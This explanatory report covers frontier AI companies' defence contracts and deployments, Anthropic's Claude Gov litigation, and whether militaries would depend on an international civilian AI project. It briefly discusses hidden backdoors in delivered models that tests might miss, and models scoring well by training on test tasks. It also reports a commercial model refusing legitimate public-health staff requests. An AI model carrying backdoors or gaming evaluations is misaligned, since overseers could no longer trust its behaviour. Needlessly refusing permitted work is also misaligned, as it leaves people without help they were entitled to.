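# Frontier AI developers as military suppliers, and whether armed forces would rely on an international AI project

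## The question and the terms it needs

Frontier AI developers are companies that train general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Since 2024 several of them have become suppliers to armed forces and intelligence agencies, chiefly in the United States. In July 2025 the US Department of Defense's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI (CDAO 2025). The department, or the Pentagon, has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025. Armed forces buy these models from companies because companies make nearly all of them. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, cites a Stanford count in which nearly 90 percent of the notable models of 2024 came from industry (*Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions*, GAO 2026).

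Some researchers have proposed that governments build the most advanced AI in a joint project with civilian aims, partly to stop companies and states from racing one another. But if armed forces want the same models and will not depend on a body that several states govern, they may build their own, and a military race would continue alongside the civilian project. Whether they would do so depends partly on technical and contractual details, such as who holds a model, who can change it and who can switch it off.

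### How developers make a model, and what the weights are

A frontier model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. The numbers that represent those strengths are the model's weights. During training, the model works through examples, and each time it makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its performance.

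The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, divides AI development into stages. Developers first collect and clean data, much of it from the internet. They then pre-train a model on billions or trillions of examples, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. This produces a base model with broad knowledge that is not specialised for any task. In post-training, developers refine the base model with further training on specialised material and with reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. This stage includes safety training, which teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. Finally, developers build a system around the model, with an interface, filters that block some inputs and outputs, and software that lets the model use tools.

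The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that acquiring the resources to develop a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Adapting a finished model costs far less. Distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model, also costs far less, but it cannot by itself produce a model better than the best one that already exists.

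Most of the expense of developing a model goes into producing its weights, which are stored in a file. A military buyer, or anyone else, with the weights and enough chips can run the model and retrain it without repeating the pre-training. Some of the model's refusals come from the weights and others from the filters around it, so a customer who holds the weights but wants different behaviour may have to change both.

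### Three ways of supplying a model

A developer can keep a model's weights on machines it controls and let customers send requests over a network, through either a web page or a programming interface (an API) that connects the model to the customer's software. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a model this way without handing over the weights. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists as safety measures the host's powers to monitor and limit use, investigate abuse, update the safeguards, revoke access and withdraw the model. A general might instead see these powers as ways a company could interrupt a military operation.

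The model can also reach the customer through a cloud company, which runs it in its own data centres and sells access alongside storage and computing. Governments like this route because the cloud company has often already passed their security checks. The Defense Information Systems Agency, which vets cloud services for the Pentagon, has cleared Google Cloud for some sensitive but unclassified work, according to Google Cloud's *U.S. Department of Defense (DoD) Provisional Authorization*. Software firms can also act as go-betweens. When CDAO announced the 2025 awards, it was already giving staff access to models through an Army workspace that runs on Ask Sage's software, and through data platforms such as Maven Smart System. An intermediary makes it harder to say who controls the model, since one company may set the rules of use while another runs the machines and sees the traffic.

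The customer can instead install the weights on its own machines. If the model is open-weight, meaning that anyone may download and run its weights, the customer needs no contract with the developer. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists working without an internet connection and reducing dependence on a few closed providers among the benefits of such models. The developer has none of the powers on the host's list over a downloaded copy. It cannot recall the copy, and the user can strip out the safeguards much more easily than with a hosted model. The customer loses something too, because a host can fix a fault for all its customers at once, whereas someone with a private copy has to find out about the fix and install it.

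A developer of closed models could also deliver weights to one customer under licence. This case is harder to classify because the customer would have the weights on its premises but might not be free to do as it liked with them. The licence might forbid alterations, the file might be encrypted, and the model would fall behind unless the developer kept sending new versions.

The weights alone don't amount to a working capability either. GAO examined 13 AI purchases by four federal departments and agencies, including the Pentagon, and most of the contracts were for services, partly because a model's reliability can decline over time and needs continual checking. Officials running some of the most sophisticated systems told GAO that the quality of the vendor's service affected results more than the quality of the algorithm. Officials on the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's Maven programme,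 which analyses imagery, initially struggled to work out how many rights they needed to buy so that other firms could compete for the work later.

### Security levels

The United States sorts official information by the harm its disclosure could cause, and the Pentagon uses a matching scale of "impact levels" for the cloud services that handle it. Akamai's *What Is IL5* lists four current levels, numbered 2, 4, 5 and 6. Levels 1 and 3 belonged to an earlier version of the scale.

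| Kind of information | What the label means | Impact level |
|---|---|---|
| Unclassified, approved for release | The public may see it | 2 |
| Controlled unclassified | Law or policy requires protection, but it is not classified | 4, or 5 where national security systems are involved |
| Secret | Disclosure could do serious damage to national security | 6 |
| Top secret | Disclosure could do exceptionally grave damage | Above the scale |

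The classification system also has a "confidential" level below secret. The National Archives' *Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI)* defines controlled information as unclassified information that law, regulation or government-wide policy requires to be safeguarded. The word "controlled" misleads some people because it sounds like a grade of secrecy.

The level determines what a model can be used for. If the Pentagon has approved a model only for level 5, staff can use it on sensitive paperwork but not on a secret war plan. A classified deployment runs on a network that holds secret information and has no connection to the public internet, so the developer's usual monitoring does not reach it unless the contract provides for that. A statement that the military uses a company's model can therefore refer to an office assistant or a tool for planning strikes, which imply very different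 degrees of dependence on the supplier.

### Other transaction agreements

The July 2025 awards were "other transaction agreements", which the Pentagon uses mostly for prototypes. These agreements don't follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook of standard clauses for ordinary federal contracts, and the two sides start from what GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025) calls a "blank sheet of paper". Congress first allowed them in 1989, for research at the Pentagon's advanced projects agency, and later extended them to the whole department and to production. They were meant to attract firms that dislike the government's usual demands on accounting and intellectual property.

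*Prototype Other Transactions*, a guide from the Defense Acquisition University, which trains the Pentagon's buyers, defines "prototype" broadly. The term covers any pilot or new defence use of commercial technology, so a chatbot already on public sale qualifies. The agreement must also meet one of several conditions, such as significant participation by a firm that does not normally do defence work. The Pentagon can go straight to production without a new competition if it chose the firm competitively, the prototype succeeds and the original agreement provided for a follow-on. Any single agreement above $500 million requires notice to Congress. The 2025 awards had ceilings of $200 million, well below that threshold. A ceiling is the most the government may spend, and actual spending can be much smaller.

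Pentagon commitments under these agreements rose from $1.8 billion in fiscal year 2016 to over $18 billion in 2024, and in March 2025 the Secretary of Defense made them the default for programmes on the department's software track. GAO warns of weaker cost oversight and less transparency. Of 18 weapon programmes it examined, ten planned to return to standard contracts for production, and officials said they could see more clearly what the contractor was spending under those contracts. For control, the most important feature of these agreements is that the parties negotiate the terms case by case, including what the military may do with a model, whether it may inspect the model and whether it keeps anything when the agreement ends.

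### The joint civilian project

A joint civilian project is a proposed programme in which several states would build frontier AI together for non-military purposes. People often call it a "CERN for AI", after the physics laboratory near Geneva that a group of countries funds and runs. GCSP, the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, dates the first public airing of the idea to a 2017 talk by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, and finds it still ambiguous, since some people mean a centre for training frontier models and others mean one for safety research. The policy researcher Miles Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, means a centre for training models, and specifies that the work be "for civilian rather than military purposes". Supporters expect that merging the developers would reduce racing by removing their fear of being overtaken. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*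 (2026) describes developers who wish, or claim to wish, to slow down and spend more on safety, but who cannot because the others would overtake them. Brundage adds that a project with a long lead could take its time, and that a small rival could not catch up even by ignoring safety. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which concerns AI able to do essentially all economically useful work, argues that a monopoly "could reduce racing", and that a larger lead than a purely American project would have might ease the pressure to develop dangerous military applications. Supporters also have a diplomatic reason to prefer a joint project, which is that other states may see a project one government runs for itself as a weapon in the making. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, proposes safeguards for an American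 project of this kind, and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) lists the worry first in its case against national projects.

These plans depend on there being no serious competitor outside the project. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* explicitly assumes that everyone else stays under restrictions. In Forethought's plan, members agree to ban frontier training anywhere else. An army with its own frontier model would be an outsider that these plans have to exclude. The word "civilian" does not resolve this, because the same models have both civilian and military uses. An article in Lawfare points out that a state that gives up frontier AI loses the civilian benefits along with the military ones, whereas a state that gives up some of its nuclear weapons can spend the money on schools or housing.

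### The argument under test

Put as premises and a conclusion, the doubt about armed forces runs as follows.

1. Militaries want frontier AI.
2. They demand sovereign control of it, meaning the ability to use, keep, inspect, change and replace a system without another party's consent.
3. An internationally governed supplier, meaning a body that provides a service under rules set by several states, none of which decides everything alone, cannot provide that control.
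4. Militaries can build substitutes, so that their needs do not depend on an outside supplier.

Conclusion: a joint civilian project leaves military racing in place.

Premise 1 is about frontier AI in particular. It would be false if armed forces were content with older or smaller models, or with narrow systems for single tasks, and if their agreements with frontier developers never moved from experiments to regular use.

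Premise 2 would be false if militaries knowingly let an outsider keep the power to restrict or withdraw a model they use for important work, and kept doing so when they had an alternative. Dependence without an alternative would be much weaker evidence against the premise. *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) describes the dilemma of mid-sized states, which can adopt American or Chinese systems and risk restrictions on service, or hold back and fall behind militarily and economically. A state in that position may accept dependence and still resent it. The premise could also be partly true, since a military might insist that nobody can cut it off in wartime but care much less about inspecting the weights.

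Premise 3 could fail because of how a project supplies its AI. If the project gave each member a copy of the weights, with permission to run and alter them, members would need its consent for very little, however many states sat on its board. Whether it would still be a civilian project is a separate question. The premise would also be doubtful if armed forces had relied on earlier international suppliers for essential services.

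Premise 4 would be false if the money, chips or skilled people were out of reach, or if an agreement against outside training held in practice. It may be true for some countries and false for others. If it held only for the United States and China, there would still be a race between those two. A state might also build a substitute by adapting an open-weight model rather than training one from scratch, in which case it matters how far that model lags behind the frontier.

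Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow from them alone. Premise 4 is that militaries can build substitutes, but the conclusion requires that they choose to, and that the substitutes be close enough to the frontier that rivals feel they must respond. The conclusion also covers only a military race, so a joint project could leave that race in place and still slow the commercial one.

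## Defense work by frontier developers since 2024

At the start of 2024, three large American developers had rules against some or all military work. OpenAI banned "military and warfare" uses of its models, Meta had a similar ban for its Llama models, and Google had pledged in 2018 not to build AI for weapons. By February 2025, all three had dropped or loosened these rules. These changes show what the companies were willing to sell, but premise 1 is about what militaries want. What the Pentagon did with the models afterwards is better evidence for the premise, especially whether they moved from pilot projects into daily work.

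### From bans to partnerships

OpenAI changed its rules first. Until 10 January 2024, its usage policy prohibited "activity that has high risk of physical harm" and gave "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. The rewritten policy still prohibited harming others and gave developing or using weapons as an example, but it omitted "military and warfare", as The Intercept reported in *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* (2024). A spokesperson, Niko Felix, said OpenAI wanted principles that were easy to remember and apply, and that it also wanted to pursue some national security work, such as cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. The following week, an OpenAI vice president, Anna Makanju, said at the World Economic Forum that the company was working with the Pentagon on cybersecurity tools, according to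 NBC San Diego.

Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, told The Intercept that a rule against weapons alone still allowed support for military operations in other ways. She thought the distinction disingenuous, because command and control systems are part of how a weapon works. Much of the developers' later defense business has been in that area. The Intercept also found custom chatbots on OpenAI's site which suggested that some military personnel were using ChatGPT for paperwork before they had permission.

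Meta followed in November 2024. The acceptable use policy for its Llama models forbade military, warfare and espionage uses, but NDTV reports that the company made an exception for American defence agencies and their contractors, and for similar bodies in Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Armed forces could already download Llama because it is open-weight, so the exception gave them permission rather than access. *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (Clegg, 2024) names 14 partner companies. Oracle was using Llama to combine aircraft maintenance documents so that technicians could diagnose faults faster. Scale AI, a firm that prepares data and adapts models, was fine-tuning it for planning operations and identifying adversaries' vulnerabilities, which is much closer to combat than aircraft maintenance is.

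Anthropic reached the secret networks that same month through a contractor. Under an arrangement with Palantir, a data analytics company, and Amazon's cloud business, defence and intelligence agencies could use Claude inside Palantir's software on systems cleared for Impact Level 6, the level for secret information. The partners' release on Business Wire, *Anthropic and Palantir Partner to Bring Claude AI Models to AWS*, mentions using Claude to find patterns in large volumes of data, review documents and support decisions under time pressure. *Big AI Pursues Military Contracts* notes that both Meta and Anthropic relied on established contractors to deal with the government's security and procurement requirements. This saved the developers years of paperwork, but also meant that the first frontier model on secret military networks was a component of another company's product.

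In December 2024 OpenAI partnered with Anduril, which makes military drones and the software that controls them, to work on defences against unmanned aircraft. They planned to combine OpenAI's models with Anduril's Lattice software so that American and allied forces could detect, assess and respond to airborne threats in real time, according to ASDNews' *Anduril Partners with OpenAI to Advance US AI Leadership* (2024). OpenAI's models would train on Anduril's data about drone threats and operations, Axios reported in *OpenAI, Anduril partner on AI drone-defense plan* (2024). Six weeks earlier, OpenAI (2024) had restated that its policies prohibited using its technology to harm people, destroy property or develop weapons. If a model takes part in bringing down an aircraft, that is hard to reconcile with the rule against destroying property, even though no one is aboard.

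Google was the last to change its position. On 4 February 2025, it removed from its AI principles a list of four "Applications we will not pursue", which included weapons and surveillance. *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (Tiku and De Vynck, 2025) reports that an archived copy of the principles from 30 January still had the list.

### What the 2025 awards bought

OpenAI won the first of the Pentagon's four agreements in June 2025, and Anthropic, Google and xAI followed in July. Anthropic described its agreement as a two-year prototype. The Pentagon included xAI even though its chatbot, Grok, had recently made a series of racist and antisemitic comments (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). The Pentagon seems to have wanted access to every leading American developer it could get, regardless of problems with any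 one product.

CDAO, the Pentagon office that made the awards, said they were for "agentic AI workflows", in which a model uses software tools to carry out a series of steps. Little more was public until September 2026, when The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) described more than 400 pages of contract documents. The outlet had obtained the documents, many of them heavily redacted, through a lawsuit. The four companies agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from warfighting and intelligence to logistics. They also agreed to advise the Pentagon on its AI strategy, brief it on how their models performed and what was coming next, forecast the risks of future models, and join its staff in tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through a simulated crisis. Google was to report on how adversaries use AI. In return, the Pentagon could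 give the companies test datasets and briefings on military missions and threats.

A later amendment, dated 27 February 2026, provides for OpenAI engineers to work inside the military, including at combatant commands, which run operations in a region or a field such as cyberspace. Sophia Goodfriend, who studies military uses of data at Cambridge, told The Intercept that the documents showed engineers "working in lockstep" with the department. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former OpenAI safety engineer, objected to the risk forecasts because a company assessing the dangers of its own products has a conflict of interest.

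The Pentagon was buying software, but also the work of the developers' staff and their knowledge of unreleased models. This fits GAO's finding that most contracts in other federal AI purchases were for services.

### Ceilings, spending and revenue

At signing, the Pentagon committed about $2 million to each of these agreements, which news reports often called "$200 million contracts". The full sums depended on the Pentagon taking up every option (Breaking Defense, 2025). It legally committed ("obligated") $1,999,998 to OpenAI at the time of the award, according to HigherGov, a database of federal contracts. The HigherGov record for Anthropic and the Google notice reproduced in EnvZone's *Google Public Sector Lands $200M DOD Contract to Develop Frontier AI* (2025) give the same figure. The fourth notice, in EnvZone's *AIQ Phase Secures $200M Defense Agreement to Build Next-Gen AI Capabilities*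 (2025), names a company called AIQ Phase. xAI probably signed through this company, because the wording matches and the four agreements have consecutive numbers. The initial commitments totaled just under $8 million, against combined ceilings of $800 million.

By the end of March 2026, the Pentagon had extended its agreement with OpenAI by a year, to June 2027, and had obligated a total of $2.0 million, according to HigherGov. The agreement's potential value had risen by one dollar. In October 2025, US Cyber Command had given OpenAI a separate $3.5 million agreement for training on an AI platform, according to another HigherGov record. That was more than the total obligated under the extended agreement.

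These figures understate what the Pentagon spends on frontier models. They cover individual agreements, and when the military uses a model through Palantir or a cloud company, it pays that company under a different contract. Spending on classified work may not appear in a public database. Even so, nothing in the database suggests that the 2025 agreements themselves became large purchases. The $800 million figure does not prove military demand, because the Pentagon never promised to spend that amount.

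The sums are also tiny relative to the sellers' revenue. AI News put OpenAI's annualised sales at over $10 billion in June 2025. If the Pentagon had spent the whole ceiling evenly over two years, it would have added at most one percent a year to that. The $2 million it obligated equals about two hours of OpenAI's sales at that rate. When Anthropic lost its Pentagon contract, it was reportedly on track for at least $18 billion of revenue in 2026, and Fortune (2026) called the loss "not a huge blow".

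In August 2025 both companies offered their products to civilian agencies almost for free. The General Services Administration, which buys for the whole federal government, announced that all three branches could have Claude for $1 (GSA, 2025), a week after it had announced ChatGPT at $1 per agency. A company might accept such prices to win customers it can charge later, and some evidence supports this explanation. GSA has since moved ChatGPT to discounted pricing by use, and Fortune puts all federal spending on technology at about $140 billion a year. According to a news report carried by LexisNexis, large corporate clients also often treat sensitive government work as a sign that a supplier can be trusted. Present income from the Pentagon therefore doesn't explain why the companies entered defence, but the hope of future income could be part of the explanation.

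### The companies' reasons and their staff's objections

The companies talk mostly about international rivalry. In Google's *Responsible AI*, the post that accompanied the new principles, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika cited a global competition for AI leadership and argued that democracies should lead. OpenAI had said much the same in October 2024, and added that it wanted to help set the norms for military use. Clegg argued that one open standard for AI would probably emerge whether or not the United States took part, and that China and others were racing to supply it.

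These statements are weak evidence of motive, because a company seeking sales would also have reason to make them. In public, all three suppliers present the work as help for one group of states against another, which is an awkward starting point for a joint civilian project meant to include both groups.

OpenAI has continued to change its position on military use. *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) says that the company's Pentagon agreement bars the military from using its technology for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons or for high-stakes automated decisions. A ban on directing autonomous weapons is much narrower than the 2024 rule against developing weapons of any kind. In its accompanying principles, OpenAI calls this an evolution and attributes it to changes in AI capabilities, safeguards and threats. OpenAI also says elected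 governments should settle many of the hardest questions about military AI, with companies informing those decisions rather than making them alone.

Employees have objected to military work, but their objections have had less effect over time. In 2018 Google staff walked out over the Pentagon's Project Maven, according to Fortune (2024). Google then let the contract lapse and adopted the pledges it removed seven years later, according to EPIC's *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles, Breaking Promise to Limit Military Use* (2025). OpenAI's partnership with Anduril also worried some of its employees, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Partners with Anduril, Leaving Some Employees Concerned Over Militarization of AI* (2024), but six months later the company accepted its Pentagon award. When OpenAI drew up its 2026 principles, it held listening sessions for staff and brought in David Kris,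 an outside national security expert, to help run the process. The 2018 episode remains a reminder to the Pentagon that it can lose a capability if a supplier's employees object.

### GenAI.mil

The Pentagon's main platform for everyday AI use is GenAI.mil, a website where staff can choose among approved commercial models. Officials unveiled it in December 2025 for more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors, with Google's Gemini as the first model. They said others would follow soon, but ChatGPT and Grok were not added until 31 August 2026, almost nine months later (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). Claude was also on the original list, but Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over limits on use ended the plan to add it.

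All three models run there at Impact Level 5. The Pentagon says the ChatGPT version is for unclassified, document-heavy work in planning, policy, logistics and administration. A person familiar with OpenAI's work gave Vincent the example of filling out travel forms.

In five months, more than 1.3 million people used the platform, wrote "tens of millions of prompts" and deployed hundreds of thousands of agents, according to the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*. No earlier use of frontier AI by an armed force is known to have involved nearly as many people. The number of prompts is less impressive, since even 90 million would be about 70 per user, or one every two days, and "tens of millions" could equally mean 20 million. Many users probably tried the platform a few times and went back to their old methods, while a smaller group used it heavily. In a letter to the Secretary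 of Defense, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) complained that the Pentagon had offered only such counts as evidence of success. The Pentagon had also claimed that users were cutting many tasks "from months to days", but it gave no examples.

GenAI.mil therefore shows that the Pentagon wants general-purpose AI for its office work and that a large share of its staff will try it. It is weaker evidence that the work needs frontier models, because a somewhat older model or a good open-weight one could probably handle tasks such as filling out travel forms.

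### Intelligence work and the classified networks

Classified work supports premise 1 better, although much less of it is public. Until early 2026 the Pentagon depended on one developer for this work. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reported in February that Claude, supplied through Palantir, was the only model available on the military's classified systems, while ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok ran on unclassified ones. Axios also reported that the military had used Claude in its raid against Nicolás Maduro, the Venezuelan leader.

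Intelligence was among the earliest uses. In 2023 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency was openly considering whether ChatGPT could help its analysts, according to The Intercept. The Washington Times (2024) reported that Anthropic and Palantir had offered Claude to the spy agencies as a way to process large amounts of data. *A Guide to the Pentagon's Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reports that by March 2026 the Pentagon was using Anthropic's technology to analyse imagery and other intelligence under the 2025 pilot, which was separate from the Palantir arrangement. It also cites two unnamed people who said American forces were using the technology in the war against Iran. The Intercept cites a Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command, which ran the bombing, used Claude for tasks that included "target identification".

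None of these accounts shows how much the model contributed to any strike, and most rely on anonymous officials. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Bloomberg News that he did not know whether the company's tools had played a part in an airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren. Still, the reports come from several outlets and describe use in real operations.

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced new agreements to put AI on its classified networks "for lawful operational use". Its first notice named seven companies: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. Oracle joined later that day (Breaking Defense, 2026), so some accounts count seven companies and others eight. The agreements cover Impact Level 6, the secret level and the top of the published scale, and "Impact Level 7", the Pentagon's label for networks above it. The War Department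 notice does not include dollar amounts.

Of the eight companies with agreements, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which now includes xAI, train frontier models. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle matter here mainly as cloud companies, and Nvidia as a chipmaker. Reflection, a start-up backed by Nvidia, had not publicly released any model when Warren wrote to the Pentagon in July, and she asked why the department had chosen it. She also complained that Congress had received no details of the contracts beyond the "lawful" use standard, despite earlier requests.

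The Pentagon said it wanted to avoid "vendor lock", meaning dependence on one supplier that is hard to leave. Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of research and engineering, called the earlier reliance on a single model a mistake, "independent of whether we had a dispute with Anthropic". *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other developers' models by 10 September, and that Michael expected the rest to follow by the end of the month. The move took about half a year, partly because the government's own order had allowed six months. The Pentagon could have removed the models without replacing them, but it installed substitutes from several companies during a war. This is probably the best evidence so far that it now treats frontier AI as something it needs.

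### How useful officials find the models

Michael told reporters that the change had "been great". He said users of the Maven targeting and intelligence software liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok far faster than both. But he was defending his own department's decision against a company that was suing the department, and he offered no test results.

Officials who spoke to Vincent anonymously about GenAI.mil disagreed with one another. One used it for "anything I can" and refused to look at the team's work until staff had run it through AI at least once, partly to force them to learn. Such a rule raises the number of users whether or not the tool helps. Another official warned the department not to "oversell where we are". This official paid for Claude at home and said it took 20 minutes there to do what took four hours on government systems. On GenAI.mil,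 the official could not connect a model to other software or an email inbox, and could not build agents. That last complaint is hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's count of hundreds of thousands of agents, unless the official and the Pentagon meant different things by the word or the official lacked a feature that others had.

The second official's problem came mostly from the system around the model. Gemini was already a leading model when it was added to GenAI.mil, and a better one would still not have had access to the inbox. For much military office work, permissions and software connections may therefore limit the benefit more than the model does, and an armed force could fall some way behind the frontier without its office staff noticing much difference.

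Michael takes the opposite view of operational work. He worried that if forces relied on one developer, its model might fall behind the frontier, leaving them with something "suboptimal" while the lead changed hands every month or so. If Pentagon buyers agree, they will keep paying for access to the newest models even where an older one would do.

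## Government versions of models and the terms of supply

For classified work, the Pentagon uses a government version of a model rather than the public chatbot. The developer adapts this version for official users, usually so that it refuses fewer requests and is approved for sensitive networks. Who controls the model after delivery depends partly on whose machines it runs on and partly on the contract, which may give control to someone other than the machines' owner.

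Anthropic's Claude Gov is the best-documented case, because Anthropic sued the Pentagon in 2026 and both sides had to explain the arrangement to a judge. Most of the technical detail in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (27 August 2026) comes from sworn statements by two Anthropic executives, so it is one side's account. But the government offered no evidence against that account, though it had strong reason to contest it and has its own people working with the installed models.

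### One model, from adaptation to replacement

The Pentagon began using Claude Gov in March 2025, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. A separate version exists because the commercial one refuses some requests that government staff need to make for their work. In 2025, the commercial Claude refused some prompts from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, presumably because a question about a dangerous pathogen looks much the same whoever asks it. Anthropic then worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's work. A military planner asking about explosives or targets would be refused far more often.

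Commercial Claude has three safeguards. Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions, software watches its use in real time and sometimes intervenes, and customers accept a usage policy that lists forbidden applications. The effects of training are in the model's weights, so every copy has them. Live monitoring is much weaker in Claude Gov. The software gives each prompt a risk score, but it cannot block a request or change the model's behaviour, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. The usage policy also applies to Claude Gov, but with fewer restrictions. By January 2026 it allowed the Pentagon's partners to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

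Before a model can go into service, both the company and the product need security approval. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which vets contractors, gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months, so that it could support classified projects. In June 2025 the Pentagon and the General Services Administration authorised Claude for cloud work at Impact Levels 4 and 5, which cover sensitive but unclassified information. Anthropic's usage restrictions were in force throughout, and the court found that the Pentagon did not regard them as a security risk at the time.

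Each new Claude model also has to pass tests by the cloud company and the Pentagon. They give it prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its behaviour with that of baseline models and with human answers. Anthropic's role is to respond to the Pentagon's feedback and requests, and it does not run or supervise the tests.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how thorough the tests are. In DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*, Heidy Khlaaf objected that testing and risk assessment usually take much longer than the Pentagon spent on the four awards of 2025. Khlaaf also noted that the department had recently halved its office for operational testing. DefenseScoop reported that CDAO did not fully explain whether or how it had vetted the four companies' models before the awards. Those complaints concern awards for prototypes, though, and the Pentagon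 can still test a model between signing a contract and using it in operations. The government's lawyers cited the testing of Claude Gov in their argument to the court, which suggests that they did not consider it a formality.

Anthropic's only role in installing Claude Gov is to provide the model to the Pentagon or its main contractor. The court found that the company cannot "access, alter, or shut down" the model after that. Other organisations run the machines, and a classified network blocks both prompts going out to Anthropic and commands coming in from it, so the company has no technical means of stopping the model during an operation.

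This is why the court called the usage policy a "purely contractual limit". Anthropic has no software that could enforce the policy and cannot directly see how the Pentagon uses the model. If the Pentagon used Claude to track Americans on a large scale, Anthropic would probably learn of it from a journalist or a whistle-blower, and could then complain, sue or end the contract. The limit still has some force, because officials and contractors who take their agreements seriously will keep to it. The Pentagon also spent months trying to remove the two remaining prohibitions, which suggests it did not expect to ignore them.

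To update Claude, Anthropic trains a new model rather than patching the old one. The new model replaces the old one completely after testing and approval, and until then the installed model does not change. Emil Michael had warned in a March memorandum that Claude might "drift" and get worse as Anthropic introduced new data. The court found no basis for this, since a deployed model is static. A static model can still become less useful, because the enemy's equipment and commanders change while the model's knowledge of them does not. GAO's advice that AI needs continual checking therefore applies to static models too.

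### What the supplier can still influence

Anthropic trains the model, so it decides how the model behaves when it is delivered. It also decides whether to supply the next model.

Michael's memorandum described Claude as a "black box" that might contain hidden biases or backdoors. In court, the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could interfere with an installed model and argued instead that a future model might contain a change that testers would struggle to detect. The judge was unpersuaded, because the Pentagon decides when to install a new model, had offered no evidence that its tests were inadequate, and did not claim that its audit of the Anthropic technology already in use had found anything malicious. Many other suppliers of defence software could also try to hide something in an update.

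The ruling settles whether the government had legal grounds to single out Anthropic, but not whether testing can show that a model will behave well. Testers can try only so many prompts, and a model that behaves well on all of them might behave badly on another, whether or not its developer intended this. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model, so the same worry would apply to models from OpenAI or Google, and to any that an international supplier delivered without letting its customers see how it had trained them.

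A supplier's power to withhold its next model matters more when models improve quickly or when the customer insists on having the newest, as the Pentagon does. In the AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) adopted on 9 January, the secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered CDAO to arrange with suppliers for the latest models to reach users within 30 days of public release. This was to be a "primary procurement criterion" for future models. The target was ambitious, given that ChatGPT and Grok later took almost nine months to join Gemini on GenAI.mil. To meet such a target, a military needs its suppliers' cooperation with every release, however securely it holds its existing copy.

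Having several suppliers makes it harder for any one of them to exploit this. Hegseth also told programme managers to use modular designs, with interfaces documented well enough for another firm to connect its product without the main contractor's help. If one developer stops supplying new models, the Pentagon can then install another's. It would still have a problem if every leading developer refused the same thing.

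The hurry could also weaken the tests, which are the Pentagon's main protection against whatever a supplier has trained into a model, deliberately or not. Hegseth set up a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend. A 30-day limit leaves testers little time to find a rare fault, and the next model may be due soon after they find it.

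### What the contract papers contain

The Pentagon can also try to influence a model before delivery. All four of the 2025 agreements contain an "information sharing" provision, according to contract papers that The Intercept obtained in 2026. The stated purpose of the prototypes is to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". A further aim is "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems, among other fields. The Pentagon was therefore paying partly to influence how the models develop.

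Under this provision, the Pentagon may share test datasets, which are collections of tasks for scoring a model on military uses. It may also share its plans for adopting AI, along with its briefings on missions and threats. A developer that knows which tasks the military cares about can train its next model to do them better. But if the developer trains on the test tasks themselves, the model may score well without being any better at the job. To measure models fairly, the Pentagon would have to keep some tasks secret from the companies, and the published passages do not show whether it does.

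Besides the performance briefings and risk forecasts, the companies give the Pentagon feedback on its plans for adopting frontier AI, and Google is to lead several seminars on the "responsible" deployment of AI. Engineers and policy experts from all four companies take part in the tabletop exercises. Talking through a crisis with the people who built a model could help officers find out what it will refuse or get wrong before they rely on it. It could also make them more dependent on those people's advice, which they would lose if the supplier withdrew its staff.

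The government redacted much of what would be most useful for judging control. Later versions of the agreements add items that the companies must deliver, but the government withheld the descriptions of these items, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. OpenAI's amendment of 27 February 2026, which covers classified networks, has a section called "System Oversight" that is entirely redacted. The released Google and xAI documents have no such section, but this proves little because the Pentagon had not yet handed over those companies' classified agreements.

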